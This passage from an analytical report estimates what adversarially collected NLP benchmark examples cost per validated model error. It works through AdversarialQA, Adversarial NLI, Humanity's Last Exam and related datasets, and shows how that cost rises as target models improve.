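The elapsed time per success was about the same for every group size, so adding a second or third person raised labor costs with almost no gain in speed. The research team attributed this to debate within the groups. Members rated how confident they were that each question would fool the model, and their ratings agreed only weakly to moderately. In three-person sessions, members were sometimes so tired that they submitted a question without resolving their disagreement.

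The numbers of successes are too small for firm conclusions about group size. If successes arrive at random at a steady rate, the calculated 95% range for the time per success is 17 to 41 minutes for one person and 30 to 77 minutes for two, so these ranges overlap. For three people, who had only five successes, it is 32 minutes to nearly four hours. The sessions were also not a controlled comparison, because the members of the pairs changed from session to session and the solo success rate rose steeply with practice.

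The expert validator had also not yet checked the claimed successes. However, the team believed it had fooled the model with ten more questions that the F1 score counted as wins for the model. Including those would cut the time per claimed success to 20 min 41 s for one person and 38 min 14 s for pairs.

Experts don't work at the pace of crowdworkers. Working alone, team members fooled the model with 43% of their questions, close to crowdworkers' 44.0% against RoBERTa in AdversarialQA. But each claimed success took them 11 times as long, because they spent 11 minutes on a question and the crowdworkers about one. The contest's target model was newer and stronger, so the extra thought may have been necessary. The rules also encouraged it by limiting each team to 100 questions without counting the time spent on them.

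The winners worked in a similar way. Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022), in *longhorns at DADC 2022*, report a model error rate of 62%, again before validation. They spent five to ten minutes per passage, working alone or in groups of up to about ten, and often wrote several questions for a promising passage. They had already learned from pilot experiments which kinds of question worked best, such as those that mention a misleading name from the passage or require a comparison of dates. The hours spent on these pilots should also count toward the working time.

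Kovatchev and colleagues had the impression that larger groups did better, which contradicts the other team's experience. Both could be right about the success rate, but a larger group needs a much higher one to make up for its extra working hours. If one person succeeds with half of their questions, a pair that spends as long on each question must succeed every time to match that person's working time per success.

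## What a validated fooling example costs in money

Splitting the total spending into writers' pay, validation, bonuses and fixed costs gives a fuller version of the earlier formula:

C = a / (f × s) + v / s + b + F / N

C is the cost per validated fooling example, and N is the number of validated examples. The pay per attempt is a, the claimed fooling rate is f and the survival share is s. Validating one claimed success costs v, and each validated example earns its writer a bonus of b. Fixed costs, F, include training and screening writers and paying for work that the organisers later discard.

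One validated example takes 1 / (f × s) attempts and 1 / s validations. In the earlier hypothetical collection, that meant ten attempts at $0.40 and two validations at $0.50, for a total of $5.00. The table below adds a bonus of $0.50 and fixed costs of $200 spread over 100 validated examples.

| Cost | Calculation | Per validated example |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | $0.40 / (0.20 × 0.50) | $4.00 |
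| Validation | $0.50 / 0.50 | $1.00 |
| Bonus | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Fixed costs | $200 / 100 | $2.00 |
| Total | | $7.50 |

Fixed costs make up more than a quarter of this price. A collection ten times as large with the same fixed costs would cost $5.70 per example, so a small pilot can overstate the cost per example of a large collection. Discarded work can enter the formula as either a fixed cost or a lower survival share, but counting it both ways inflates the price.

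The formula applies almost unchanged to *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021), which paid writers $0.20 per question plus a $0.50 bonus for each validated example. At a validated success rate of 20.7% against RoBERTa, each validated example cost $0.97 in base pay, or $1.47 with the bonus. This excludes the expert's time and the fixed costs.

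Other payment rules change the terms. Kaushik and colleagues paid their bonus for every model error, before any validation, so their bonus term is b / s. Wallace and colleagues had at least three people label every sentence, including those that had not fooled the model, so their validation term is v / (f × s). In the hypothetical collection, checking everything would raise the cost of validation from $1.00 to $5.00 per example, but that money would also buy checked training data. Writers produced 11,000 sentences against the model that Wallace and colleagues kept retraining, and 6,911 passed validation, including sentences that had not fooled the model.

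### The AdversarialQA bill

Bartolo and colleagues reported spending about $27,000 in total on their 2020 dataset AdversarialQA, or $0.75 for each of its 36,000 questions. This covered training and screening writers, collecting questions and validating them.

Writers earned $2.00 for a task of up to five questions that fooled the target model. If every task had produced five, 36,000 questions would have taken 7,200 tasks and cost at least $14,400. At an average of four questions per task, the cost would have been $18,000. That leaves at most $12,600 of the total bill for validators, screening, discarded work and any fees to Amazon.

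During screening, each candidate practised writing questions and marking answers, then completed a full task against BiDAF, the weakest of the three target models. The researchers reviewed every candidate's output themselves, and the $27,000 probably doesn't include the cost of their time. When they tried restricting the work to people with Amazon's "Master" qualification, quality did not change substantially, but output fell by nearly 90%.

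The price of $0.75 is right only if all 30,000 unchecked training questions are valid. In the development and test sets, validators could answer 87.95% of the questions aimed at BiDAF, 85.41% of those aimed at BERT and 82.63% of those aimed at RoBERTa. If the training questions are valid at the same rates, about 25,600 of them are valid. Adding the 6,000 confirmed questions gives about 31,600 valid questions, at $0.85 each.

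Strictly, only the 6,000 confirmed questions are validated fooling examples, and dividing the total cost by that number gives $4.50 each. This overstates the cost, since most of the money went to training questions that are probably sound. A better estimate would add the cost of checking the training set. Collecting three answers per question at a hypothetical $0.10 per answer would add $9,000 and bring the price to $1.14 per valid question.

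This calculation does not use the claimed fooling rate, because Bartolo and colleagues paid by the task and not by the attempt. A failed question took up the writer's time but cost the organisers nothing extra. Writers therefore earned less per hour when the model was harder to fool. At $2.00 a task, they earned $13.05 an hour against BiDAF, where a task took 551.8 seconds on average, and $10.49 an hour against RoBERTa, where it took 686.4 seconds.

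The low price of AdversarialQA therefore partly reflects low wages. At $15 an hour, the rate Kaushik and colleagues aimed for, a RoBERTa task would have cost $2.86. With five questions per task, that is $0.57 per question instead of $0.40, before validation and fixed costs.

### The dollar quoted for Adversarial NLI

Nie and colleagues increased the pay for Adversarial NLI as the rounds got harder but give no amounts. The only published price is in *Dynabench*, where Kiela and colleagues put the average cost of creating and validating an Adversarial NLI example at "closer to $1.00", citing a personal communication from the dataset's creators. Four researchers, including Nie and Kiela, worked on both papers, so the number is probably reliable.

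The $1.00 cost per "example" could refer to every sentence in the dataset or only to validated fooling examples. If it refers to every sentence, a validated fooling example cost about $10.50, because only 9.52% of the sentences became one. Otherwise, a validated fooling example cost $1.00.

Working time can help test the two readings. An attempt took about 50 seconds, so $1.00 per sentence would come to $72 an hour. Subtracting validators' pay would lower this rate only slightly, since fewer than one sentence in five went to validators. Such a rate seems implausibly high for Mechanical Turk in 2019.

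Pay for ordinary NLI writing supports the same conclusion. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) reports paying $0.30 to $0.40 per sentence, with a target of $15 an hour, which implies 72 to 96 seconds of work per sentence. On the first reading, Nie and colleagues would have paid more than twice as much for an attempt that took less time. Kiela and colleagues also compare the $1.00 with the prices of two ordinary NLI datasets, both given per validated example, so they may well have meant the $1.00 as a price per validated example too.

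The second reading also has a weakness, because it implies low pay. Even if the whole dollar went to writers, they earned only about $6.90 an hour for the 521 seconds of writing behind each validated example, and they earned less if the same dollar also paid the validators. That is still easier to believe than $72.

The $1.00 could also be the cost of each claimed success, including checking. Validators confirmed about half of the claims, so a validated example would then have cost about $1.95, and writers would have earned up to $13 an hour. All figures in the table below are calculated.

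| What $1.00 bought | Total bill | Writers' hourly pay, at most | Cost per validated fooling example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any sentence | $169,000 | $72 | $10.50 |
| A claimed success | $31,000 | $13 | $1.95 |
| A validated fooling example | $16,000 | $6.90 | $1.00 |

The best guess is that Nie and colleagues paid between $1 and $2, but no source confirms this. The wording of the comparison in *Dynabench* best fits the bottom row, the wages in the middle row look the most plausible, and the top row is very unlikely.

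Repeating the work at $15 an hour would cost more than that. The 521 seconds of writing would cost $2.17. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* reports pay of $0.15 to $0.175 for labelling a ready-made pair of sentences, a job much like a validator's. Each claim needs two or three such judgements, and each validated example needs about two claims, so validation would add roughly $0.60 to $1.00. The total is about $3 before bonuses and fixed costs, for examples that fool target models from 2018 and 2019.

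### Humanity's Last Exam

Crowdworkers' piece rates don't help much in pricing questions that only specialists can write. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan and colleagues offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

The later version in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), adds a count for an intermediate stage. About 6,000 of the roughly 13,000 questions that fooled the models became candidates after expert review and revision. The organisers and trained reviewers then chose the 2,500 public questions and a private set from these candidates.

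| $500,000 divided by | Number | Prize money for each |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 70,000 | $7 |
| Questions that fooled the models | 13,000 | $38 |
| Candidates after expert review | 6,000 | $83 |
| Public questions | 2,500 | $200 |

The $200 is an average, and hardly anyone received that amount. Even if all 550 prizes went to public questions, the other 1,950 public questions earned their writers no money. The average also overstates the prize money per accepted question, because the same fund also covered the private set. If all 6,000 candidates were valid and the organisers did not need them all, the prize money per valid question was $83.

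The table counts all accepted answers as correct, but experts sometimes disagree with them. Phan and colleagues had reviewers audit two samples of 200 questions before release, and estimated from the second audit a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the public set. Removing that share would leave about 2,115 questions and raise the prize money to $236 per question. Removing them all is probably too strict, since an expert can be wrong about a question outside their research. In a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions, the disagreement rate was about 18% when several reviewers weighed each case, but 25% when one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question.

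The larger problem with the $200 figure is that it leaves out labour. Most contributors worked for the chance of a prize or for co-authorship, and the hours they spent on the roughly 57,000 attempts that failed to fool the models are unknown. To illustrate with invented figures, if each of the 13,000 successful questions took an hour to write and the writers charged $50 an hour, those questions alone would cost $650,000, more than the prize fund. A company that cannot offer authorship of a well-known paper would have to replace that incentive with money.

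The fund also leaves out the time of the reviewers, who held graduate degrees. Each question received one to three reviews in the first round alone, so 13,000 questions needed 13,000 to 39,000 reviews. Reviewers did not have to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. At five minutes per review, the first round would have taken about 1,100 to 3,250 hours. Many reviews probably took longer, because reviewers also scored the questions and suggested improvements.

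The short limit pushed some checking to later stages. Phan and colleagues recruited students to solve a sample of questions in full and, after release, invited the public to report errors. The organisers checked every report by hand, sometimes with the question's writer. They also reviewed questions that models could answer with a search engine but not without one, and removed those whose answers were easy to find online.

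Testing against models is a further expense, though probably a smaller one. Questions with images went to four models and text-only questions to six. If every attempt went to every eligible model, 70,000 attempts required between 280,000 and 420,000 answers, which another model graded. Adversarial collections from 2019 to 2021 also had this expense, but a BERT-sized model costs far less to run than OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which was one of the targets here.

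In the formula's terms, *Humanity's Last Exam* paid nothing per attempt and replaced the bonus with something like a lottery. Its $200 per question is best read as the cash part of a much larger cost.

### Pay and rejection rates in newer datasets

Some organisers pay specialists directly, which gives a better idea of what their time costs. For *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026), a set of science questions from ByteDance's Seed group and its collaborators, doctoral students at leading Chinese universities earned 2,500 yuan (about $360) for each question they wrote. Reviewers earned 350 yuan (about $50) for each question they checked. These conversions assume seven yuan to the dollar.

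The 2,500 yuan paid for much more than a question that fools a model. The writer had to start from a recent theoretical paper and write a question, an answer, a chain of reasoning between them and a list of the concepts needed. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 then had to fail the question three times without the list. With the list, a model had to be right at least once in three tries and wrong at least once. If it was right every time, the writer could make the question harder and test it again. The writer then collected documents that contained the concepts and others on the same topic that were of no use.

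The paper does not give a rejection rate, so 2,850 yuan, or about $410, is only a minimum for one accepted question. At a 50% rejection rate, an accepted question would cost 3,200 yuan if the organisers paid reviewers for every check but writers only for accepted questions, and 5,700 yuan if they also paid writers for rejected ones. Setting a budget therefore requires knowing both the rejection rate and who bears the cost of rejected questions.

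*FinInteract* (2026) does report both cost and yield, but language models wrote its questions. These ambiguous questions about company filings test whether a model can work out what the user wants. One model looked for suitable passages and drafted the questions, and another verified them. The process accepted 11.3% of candidate passages and cost an average of $0.035 per candidate, so each accepted question cost $0.31.

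The verifier approved 98.5% of the drafts it checked. Nearly all rejections came earlier, when the first model found no real ambiguity in a passage. Each rejected passage cost only $0.02, but there were almost eight of them for every accepted question. They therefore account for about half of the $0.31 total per question.

This price is not comparable with the human ones. Writers did not try to fool a target model, and the $0.31 covers only fees for using the models. People also spot-checked 10–20% of the accepted questions, and *FinInteract* leaves their labour out. If a specialist on $60 an hour spent five minutes on each of 15% of the questions, the checking would add $0.75 per accepted question, more than twice the cost of generating it. (The wage and the five minutes are invented.)

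## The cost compared with ordinary annotation

Adversarial collection usually costs more than ordinary annotation per example written, but it can cost less per example that fools the model. Ordinary writers also sometimes fool models without trying, so someone who wants only fooling examples could pay for ordinary writing, run the target model on it and keep the validated errors.

Adversarial writing is the cheaper source of fooling examples whenever it raises the yield by a larger factor than the price. To take invented figures, suppose an ordinary example costs $0.50 and 1% of ordinary examples turn out to be validated errors, while an adversarial attempt costs $0.75 and succeeds 3% of the time. The adversarial attempt costs 1.5 times as much but is three times as likely to produce a fooling example, so each fooling example costs $25 instead of $50.

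### Prices per example

Kiela and colleagues compare the cost of Adversarial NLI with that of two ordinary NLI datasets, SNLI (2015) and MultiNLI (2018), whose writers were not trying to fool a model.

| Dataset | Price per example | What the price covers |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | about $0.50 | Writing and validation, for 20,000 separately validated examples |
| MultiNLI | $0.64 | The same, for 40,000 validated examples |
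| Adversarial NLI | closer to $1.00 | Average for writing and validation |

On these figures, an Adversarial NLI example cost twice as much as one from SNLI and 56% more than one from MultiNLI. The datasets' creators gave all three prices in personal communications, without a breakdown, so bonuses, screening and platform fees may not be counted the same way in each. The SNLI and MultiNLI prices also apply only to validated examples, and unvalidated ones must cost less. Validated examples are a small part of each dataset, totaling 60,000 across the two, compared with the roughly 943,000 training examples that Nie and colleagues used from them.

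Kiela and colleagues say adversarial data tends to be more expensive because some attempts fail to fool the model and the successful ones need validation. Nie and colleagues had already argued that validating ordinary data is probably a good idea too, in which case validation is not an extra cost of the adversarial method.

This reply is sound, but it cannot explain the gap in the table, because all three prices already include validation. Some of the gap may arise because the passages in Adversarial NLI run to several sentences and take longer to read than SNLI's short image captions. The adversarial price might therefore have been higher than SNLI's even if annotators had not had to fool a model.

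Validation can even be cheaper in an adversarial collection. A project that validates all its ordinary data has to check every example, whereas Adversarial NLI's validators saw only the claimed successes, about 185 out of every 1,000 examples. The drawback is that most of the training examples went unchecked, and Nie and colleagues acknowledge that there is probably room for improvement there. They also argue that unchecked attempts can still be useful for training and that the task gave writers a better incentive to do good work. They left a detailed comparison of cost and time to future research.

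### The same prices per fooling example

The other reason, failed attempts, applies to both methods if the buyer wants fooling examples, because most ordinary examples also fail to fool the model. Nie and colleagues tested their target models on SNLI and MultiNLI. BERT, the target in the first round, got 8.7% of SNLI and about 13% of MultiNLI wrong. The RoBERTa models used as later targets got about 7% and 9% wrong. Dividing the price of an ordinary example by these error rates gives a cost of roughly $4.80 to $7.00 per fooling example.

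A validated fooling example in Adversarial NLI cost $1.00 or $1.95 under the two plausible readings of the $1.00 figure, well below the cost of ordinary annotation. Adversarial collection was more expensive on both comparisons only under the very unlikely reading, which puts the cost at $10.50.

This conversion is unfair to ordinary annotation because ordinary annotation's prices include validating every example, while a buyer of fooling examples would run the model first and validate only its errors. At the $15 an hour used earlier, ordinary NLI writers earned $0.30 to $0.40 per sentence. With the same error rates, writing costs $2.20 to $5.60 per model error, compared with $2.17 per validated fooling example in Adversarial NLI. The adversarial method's advantage is therefore much smaller, and at the low end of that range the two costs are almost equal.

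The error rates could be too low, because the models had trained on hundreds of thousands of SNLI and MultiNLI sentences and would probably make more mistakes on sentences from new writers working on new passages. They could also be too high, because some of the apparent mistakes must be debatable labels. A fair comparison requires both groups of writers to work on the same passages for the same pay, with their sentences tested against the same model.

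### An experiment with both kinds of writing

In 2021, Bartolo and colleagues ran this comparison for question answering as the baseline for testing software that suggests questions to writers. One group wrote ordinary questions, while the other tried to fool an ELECTRA model under a bonus scheme. Three validators checked each question. The vMER of the ordinary questions measures how often writers fooled the model by accident.

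| | Ordinary writing | Adversarial writing |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per question | 57.2 s | 61.5 s |
| vMER | 0.63% | 1.86% |
| Time per validated fooling example | 11,537 s | 4,863 s |
| Questions per validated fooling example (calculated) | 159 | 54 |

The median adversarial question took 7.5% longer to write, but adversarial writers fooled the model three times as often. They therefore spent about 1 hour 21 minutes writing per validated fooling example, compared with 3 hours 12 minutes for ordinary writers. At $15 an hour, the writing for each example would cost $20 with the adversarial method and $48 with the ordinary one.

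The reported time for ordinary writing, like the earlier adversarial figure, is longer than the median time divided by the vMER (about 9,080 seconds). Bartolo and colleagues give no formula for either figure, but they probably used total or mean time.

If so, multiplying the reported times by the vMERs gives a mean time per question of about 73 seconds for ordinary writing and 90 for adversarial writing. Adversarial questions would then have taken 24% longer rather than 7.5%, and the higher figure is more realistic for budgeting. The pattern is plausible because, under a bonus design, many writers may type a question at the usual speed while a few spend several minutes trying to fool the model, which would raise the mean much more than the median.

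Validators' time is a less likely explanation. Three validators per question should add a similar amount of time in both groups, but the unexplained time is about 15 seconds per ordinary question and 29 seconds per adversarial one. Validation alone could explain both figures only if adversarial questions took about twice as long to check.

With either premium, adversarial writing is still much cheaper per fooling example. It would lose this advantage only if each question took about three times as long to write as an ordinary one. The size of the advantage is less certain because both error rates are very low. In two groups of 2,000 questions, for example, these rates would give about 13 and 37 fooling examples. With so few, the true ratio of the yields could be anywhere from 1.6 to 5.6. Even a ratio of 1.6 would more than offset the 24% premium in writing time.

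If three validators check every question, a fooling example requires about 476 judgements by the ordinary method and 161 by the adversarial one. At a hypothetical $0.10 per judgement, validation adds $48 and $16, roughly doubling the cost per fooling example for both methods. A buyer who wants only fooling examples can avoid most of this expense by sending validators only the questions that the model got wrong. For a buyer who wants all the questions, validation costs the same per question with either method, and ordinary questions are cheaper overall.

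A must-fool design, which gives writers more reason to persist, would probably widen the differences in both price per example and yield.

### Paying people to find errors

An organisation that already has plenty of material can run its model on that material and pay people to check the output, rather than to write new examples. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) compared this kind of checking with an early form of adversarial collection. The study tested two classifiers, one for hate speech and one for adult content, of the kind advertisers use to keep their ads off such web pages.

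Workers on Mechanical Turk searched the web for pages that a classifier would misclassify. They earned one cent for the basic task and up to 50 cents for a page that caused an error. The payment rose with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer and became final only after trusted judges inspected the pages.

An earlier version of the scheme paid workers for finding classifier mistakes in either direction. Workers mostly sent in harmless pages that the classifier had flagged as hate speech, because these were easier to find. Attenberg and colleagues cared more about hate speech that the classifier had passed as harmless, so they split the work into two separate tasks. Without such a split, a low cost per error may only mean that workers are submitting the errors that are easiest to find.

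For comparison, other people inspected a stratified sample with equal numbers of pages from each band of the classifier's confidence. This sample contained many more doubtful cases than a random one would, so it was a fairly demanding baseline.

| Classifier | Errors among sampled pages | Errors among pages workers submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 16% | more than 25% |
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |

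Attenberg and colleagues conclude that their scheme finds errors more efficiently, but they measure errors per page inspected, not per dollar. At those rates, finding one error in hate speech detection took 11 inspections with sampling and just under four with paid searchers. If every error earned the full 50 cents and every submission one cent, the saved inspections would cover the searchers' pay only if each inspection cost more than about 7 cents. For adult content, where the gap in error rates is smaller, the break-even point is about 24 cents per inspection.

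The rates in the last column are also not vMERs, because workers saw the classifier's prediction before deciding whether to submit a page and could drop the pages it classified correctly. The 25% and 27% are closer to survival shares, and they leave out the time workers spent on pages they never submitted.

The two methods also found different kinds of errors. In a quarter of the errors that searchers found, the classifier had labeled an offensive page harmless with 100% confidence. Most errors in the sample were near misses, on pages where the classifier had low confidence. Inspecting only the least certain pages would have found more errors per inspection, but they would all have been near misses.

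Serious errors are expensive to find by random sampling. Attenberg and colleagues give the example of a classifier that is right 95% of the time, on a web where one page in 1,000 contains hate speech. Someone would have to inspect about 20,000 random pages to find one piece of hate speech that the classifier had missed, which would cost $1,400 at 7 cents per inspection. The case for paying people to look for errors is therefore stronger when the errors are rarer.

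### A price from 2026

Most of these prices are old, and the best recent figure for ordinary questions is only loosely comparable. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) assembled more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages to test what models know about particular regions. Contributors could choose either co-authorship or $0.50 to $0.70 per question and answer, with a higher rate for larger contributions.

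Questions that needed manual extraction from the source earned a $0.05 bonus each, and a contribution covering more than two subject areas earned 10% extra. A contributor who delivered 1,000 such questions would have received $770. Above 2,000 questions, the rate dropped to $50 per additional 1,000, so someone who delivered 10,000 would have earned $1,800 before bonuses, an average of $0.18 per question.

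These payments bought existing questions, mostly from school, university and professional exams. Contributors had to find the exams and prepare the questions, but they didn't have to think of questions or work out the answers. The price therefore probably understates the cost of ordinary writing, and it is certainly not evidence that writing now costs the same as it did for SNLI and MultiNLI.

It is more useful for estimating the cost of another way to find model errors. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most accurate model that Romanou and colleagues tested, answered 79.7% of the questions correctly in their original languages, averaged across languages. At the base rates of $0.50 to $0.70, each question it missed would have cost about $2.50 to $3.50 to collect. That is far less than the $200 in prize money for each public question in *Humanity's Last Exam*, although the questions are much easier and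 newer models would presumably miss fewer of them. The errors are also only claimed, because native speakers checked that the questions matched the original exams, which would not catch a wrong answer in an exam's key.

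## How the cost rises as target models improve

A validated fooling example costs more when the target model is better, because writers need more attempts to find a real mistake. Validators also reject a larger share of the claimed successes, since real mistakes become rarer while writers mislabel their own inputs about as often as before.

### How labelling mistakes raise the price

Suppose the model gets a share m of valid inputs wrong, writers mislabel a share e of their attempts, and the two kinds of mistake are independent. If there are only two labels, each attempt has one of four outcomes.

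| Writer's label | Model's label | Result | Share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | No claim | (1 − m)(1 − e) |
| Right | Wrong | Real success | m(1 − e) |
| Wrong | Right | False alarm | e(1 − m) |
| Wrong | Wrong | No claim, because the labels match | me |

With perfect validators, the vMER is m(1 − e), and the survival share is

s = m(1 − e) / [m(1 − e) + e(1 − m)]

When the model and the writers make mistakes equally often, exactly half of the claimed fooling examples pass validation. Once the model makes fewer mistakes than the writers, most of them fail.

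The next table uses an e of 8%, a price of $0.10 per attempt and a price of $0.30 per validation. These inputs are invented, and the other values are calculated from them.

| Model errs on | Claimed fooling rate | vMER | Survival share | Cost per validated fooling example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of valid inputs | 24.8% | 18.4% | 74% | $0.95 |
| 8% | 14.7% | 7.4% | 50% | $1.96 |
| 1% | 8.8% | 0.9% | 10% | $13.75 |

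The model's errors fall by a factor of 20 from the top row to the bottom, but the claimed fooling rate falls by a factor of less than three. The claimed rate would be 8% even if the model were perfect, because writers would still mislabel some inputs. A project that publishes only claimed rates will therefore make a strong model look much easier to fool than it is.

Of the $13.75 in the bottom row, $10.87 pays for writing and $2.88 for validation. If writers were more careful and mislabelled 2% of their attempts instead of 8%, the cost would fall only to $11.11, because most of the money pays for attempts that the model handles correctly.

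Real validators also let some faulty examples through. Under the assumptions used earlier for Adversarial NLI's voting rule, 90% of sound examples pass, as do 22% of faulty ones. Faulty examples would make up 8% of the accepted set when the model errs on 20% of inputs, but 68% when it errs on 1%. A rule that works well against a weak model can therefore yield mostly faulty examples against a strong one. The stricter rule of Wallace and colleagues would reduce the faulty share from 68% to about a third, but it would require more judgements and reject more sound examples.

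The assumption of independence is probably too optimistic. A sentence subtle enough to fool a strong model is also more likely to confuse the person writing it, so e may rise as m falls.

### Adversarial NLI round by round

Nie and colleagues replaced their target model twice, so their data allow a first test of this reasoning. The tries and seconds are the published means per success, which leave out much of the effort, as explained earlier. Asterisks mark calculated values.

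| Round and target model | Claimed fooling rate | vMER | Survival share* | Attempts per validated example* | Mean tries | Mean seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, BERT-Large | 29.68% | 18.33% | 62% | 5.5 | 3.4 | 199 |
| 2, RoBERTa models | 16.59% | 8.07% | 49% | 12.4 | 6.4 | 355 |
| 3, retrained RoBERTa models | 17.47% | 8.60% | 49% | 11.6 | 6.4 | 284 |
| 3, Wikipedia passages only | 14.79% | 6.92% | 47% | 14.5 | 7.4 | 337 |

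On Wikipedia passages alone, the number of attempts per validated example rose in both the second and third rounds. The third round as a whole seems slightly easier for writers than the second, but it added news, fiction, transcripts of trials and debates, and how-to articles to the Wikipedia passages used exclusively in the first two. Writers' tactics depend on the text. For example, Wikipedia articles often open with dates, and about a third of the validated examples checked from the first two rounds depended on numbers or dates.

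At the invented prices of $0.10 and $0.30, the cost per validated example on Wikipedia passages would have been $1.03, then $1.86, then $2.09.

The survival share fell by less than the derivation predicts. Rejected claims made up 11.4% of attempts in the first round and 7.9% on the third round's Wikipedia passages. If writers had kept mislabelling at the same rate, this share would have risen slightly. Solving the two equations for each round gives a mislabelling rate of about 14% in the first round and 9% in the later ones. If the rate had stayed at 14%, only a third of the claims on the last set of passages would have survived, instead of 47%. These estimates are rough because the task had three labels and validators also made mistakes, but they suggest that writers became more careful or that the organisers became better at choosing them.

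Between the first two rounds, Nie and colleagues retrained on the writers' examples, switched from BERT to RoBERTa, and added FEVER, a non-adversarial dataset of factual claims. The first round's test sentences had all fooled BERT. A RoBERTa model trained on the same data as BERT got 47.6% of them right. Adding FEVER raised this to 54.0%, and then adding the first round's examples raised it to 68.7%. Most of the gain on these sentences therefore came without adversarial data, although part of the 47.6% arose because some of the sentences exploited quirks of BERT.

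The second and third rounds both used RoBERTa, and the main change to the target was that its training data now included the second round's examples. Attempts per validated example on Wikipedia passages rose by 17% from the second round to the third, compared with 127% from the first to the second. The 17% figure is therefore the better guide to how much a round of adversarial training increased the attempts needed in this project.

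Nie and colleagues also raised the limit on tries from five to ten after the first round, which by itself increases the average number of tries per success. If every try has a 30% chance of success, the average rises from 2.3 to 3.0 with no change in the model. The limit has less effect on the number of attempts per validated example. Pay also rose from round to round, so the cost per validated example must have grown faster than the number of attempts.

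Writing time grew more slowly than the number of attempts. Dividing the mean seconds by the mean number of attempts gives about 59 seconds per attempt in the first round, 56 in the second and 46 on the third round's Wikipedia passages. If failed attempts took as long as successful ones, a validated example took 5.3 minutes of writing in the first round, 11.5 in the second and 11.0 in the third, even though the third round took more attempts per example than the second.

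### Question answering against stronger targets

In AdversarialQA, Bartolo and colleagues kept the task, pay and source of passages the same for three target models. The second column gives the share of ordinary SQuAD questions on which each model's answer did not exactly match the reference answer.

| Target model | SQuAD answers not matching | Claimed fooling rate | Answerable questions | Time per task | Rejected claims per 100 attempts* |
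|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 34.5% | 59.4% | 87.95% | 552 s | 7.2 |
| BERT-Large | 17.3% | 47.1% | 85.41% | 722 s | 6.9 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 13.1% | 44.0% | 82.63% | 686 s | 7.6 |

The last column fits the derivation well. Rejected claims stayed near seven per 100 attempts whichever model the writers faced, so the survival share fell mainly because real successes became rarer. Bartolo and colleagues offer another explanation, that questions written against stronger models are more complex and harder for validators to answer. This probably contributes, since a randomly chosen validator gave exactly the writer's answer to 62.6% of the test questions aimed at BiDAF and 58.7% of those aimed at RoBERTa.

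Better performance on SQuAD had a surprisingly small effect on the writing time needed per validated question. RoBERTa's error rate on SQuAD was 62% lower than BiDAF's, but writers' claimed fooling rate was only 26% lower. Assuming every task produced five successes, writing time per validated question rose 32%, from about 125 seconds for BiDAF to 166 for RoBERTa. BERT took slightly longer than RoBERTa, at 169 seconds, even though writers fooled it more often.

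The organisers paid writers a flat rate per task, so pay per validated question rose by only 6%, from about $0.45 to $0.48. Cost in dollars can therefore hide a clear increase in working time.

*Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* later compared target models while holding more things constant. The organisers randomly assigned writers to four models and paid the same rates for each. Three were RoBERTa-Large models trained on different data, which in one case included adversarial questions written by software.

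| Training data of the RoBERTa target | vMER | Questions per validated example* | Writers' pay per validated example* |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 20.7% | 4.8 | $1.47 |
| SQuAD and AdversarialQA | 17.6% | 5.7 | $1.64 |
| The same, plus software-written questions | 8.8% | 11.4 | $2.77 |

The models in each row had the same size and architecture, so the increase came from training on harder questions. Pay rose less steeply than the number of questions because $0.50 of each price is a fixed bonus.

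By the end of 2021, the validated model error rate (vMER) had fallen to 1.86% for an ELECTRA model that also trained on software-written questions, so each validated example took 81 minutes of writing. Bartolo and colleagues attribute the drop from 8.8% to a more robust model and stricter validation. Stricter validation lowers the vMER even if the model stays the same, so the nearly fivefold rise in questions per validated example overstates the gain in robustness.

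### Twenty rounds with a fixed and an updated target

When the cost per validated example rises from one round to the next, the writers may have changed as well as the model. They may have become bored, run out of good ideas or been replaced. Wallace and colleagues separated these effects from the model's effect by running three NLI collections in parallel for 20 rounds. One group of writers faced a RoBERTa model that never changed. A second group started with the same model, but it was trained further on the group's accepted sentences after every round. A third group wrote without seeing a model.

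Each group wrote 550 sentences per round about the same ten passages. The three groups worked at the same time of day, and nobody could work for more than one. The fooling rate counts only sentences that other people labelled correctly and the model got wrong. It stayed roughly level against the fixed model, with some variation that Wallace and colleagues attributed to differences between writers, and it fell against the updated model. They published the rates by round only as a chart.

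If fatigue or a shortage of ideas had driven up the cost, it should have risen for the fixed model as well, but the rate there stayed level. This also suggests that practice had little overall effect, whereas the solo writer described earlier went from 0% to 61% in four sessions. Crowdworkers come and go, and more than 100 people contributed to each collection, so most probably never got that much practice.

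Validators discarded more sentences from the groups that faced a model, but updating the model made little difference to this.

| Collection | Sentences written | Sentences kept | Discarded* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No target model | 11,000 | 7,684 | 30.1% |
| Fixed target | 11,000 | 7,102 | 35.4% |
| Updated target | 11,000 | 6,911 | 37.2% |

These are shares of all sentences, including those that did not fool the model, so they cannot be compared with other projects' survival shares. They show that an improving target raised the cost mostly because sentences fooled it less often, and much less because of extra waste.

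Each sentence probably took more work to write as well. Sentences written against the updated model averaged 12.1 words, compared with 10.9 for the fixed model and 10.1 with no model. Grammar also grew more complex over the rounds with the updated model, but stayed about the same in the other two collections. The cost per attempt may therefore rise along with the number of attempts, and the derivation above does not include that increase.

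The design makes the model improve unusually fast because by the end it has trained on about 700 sentences for each passage. The price would probably rise more slowly in a project that uses new passages in every round. The updated model did no better than the original on NLI tests about other texts.

### Minutes per success in a randomised test

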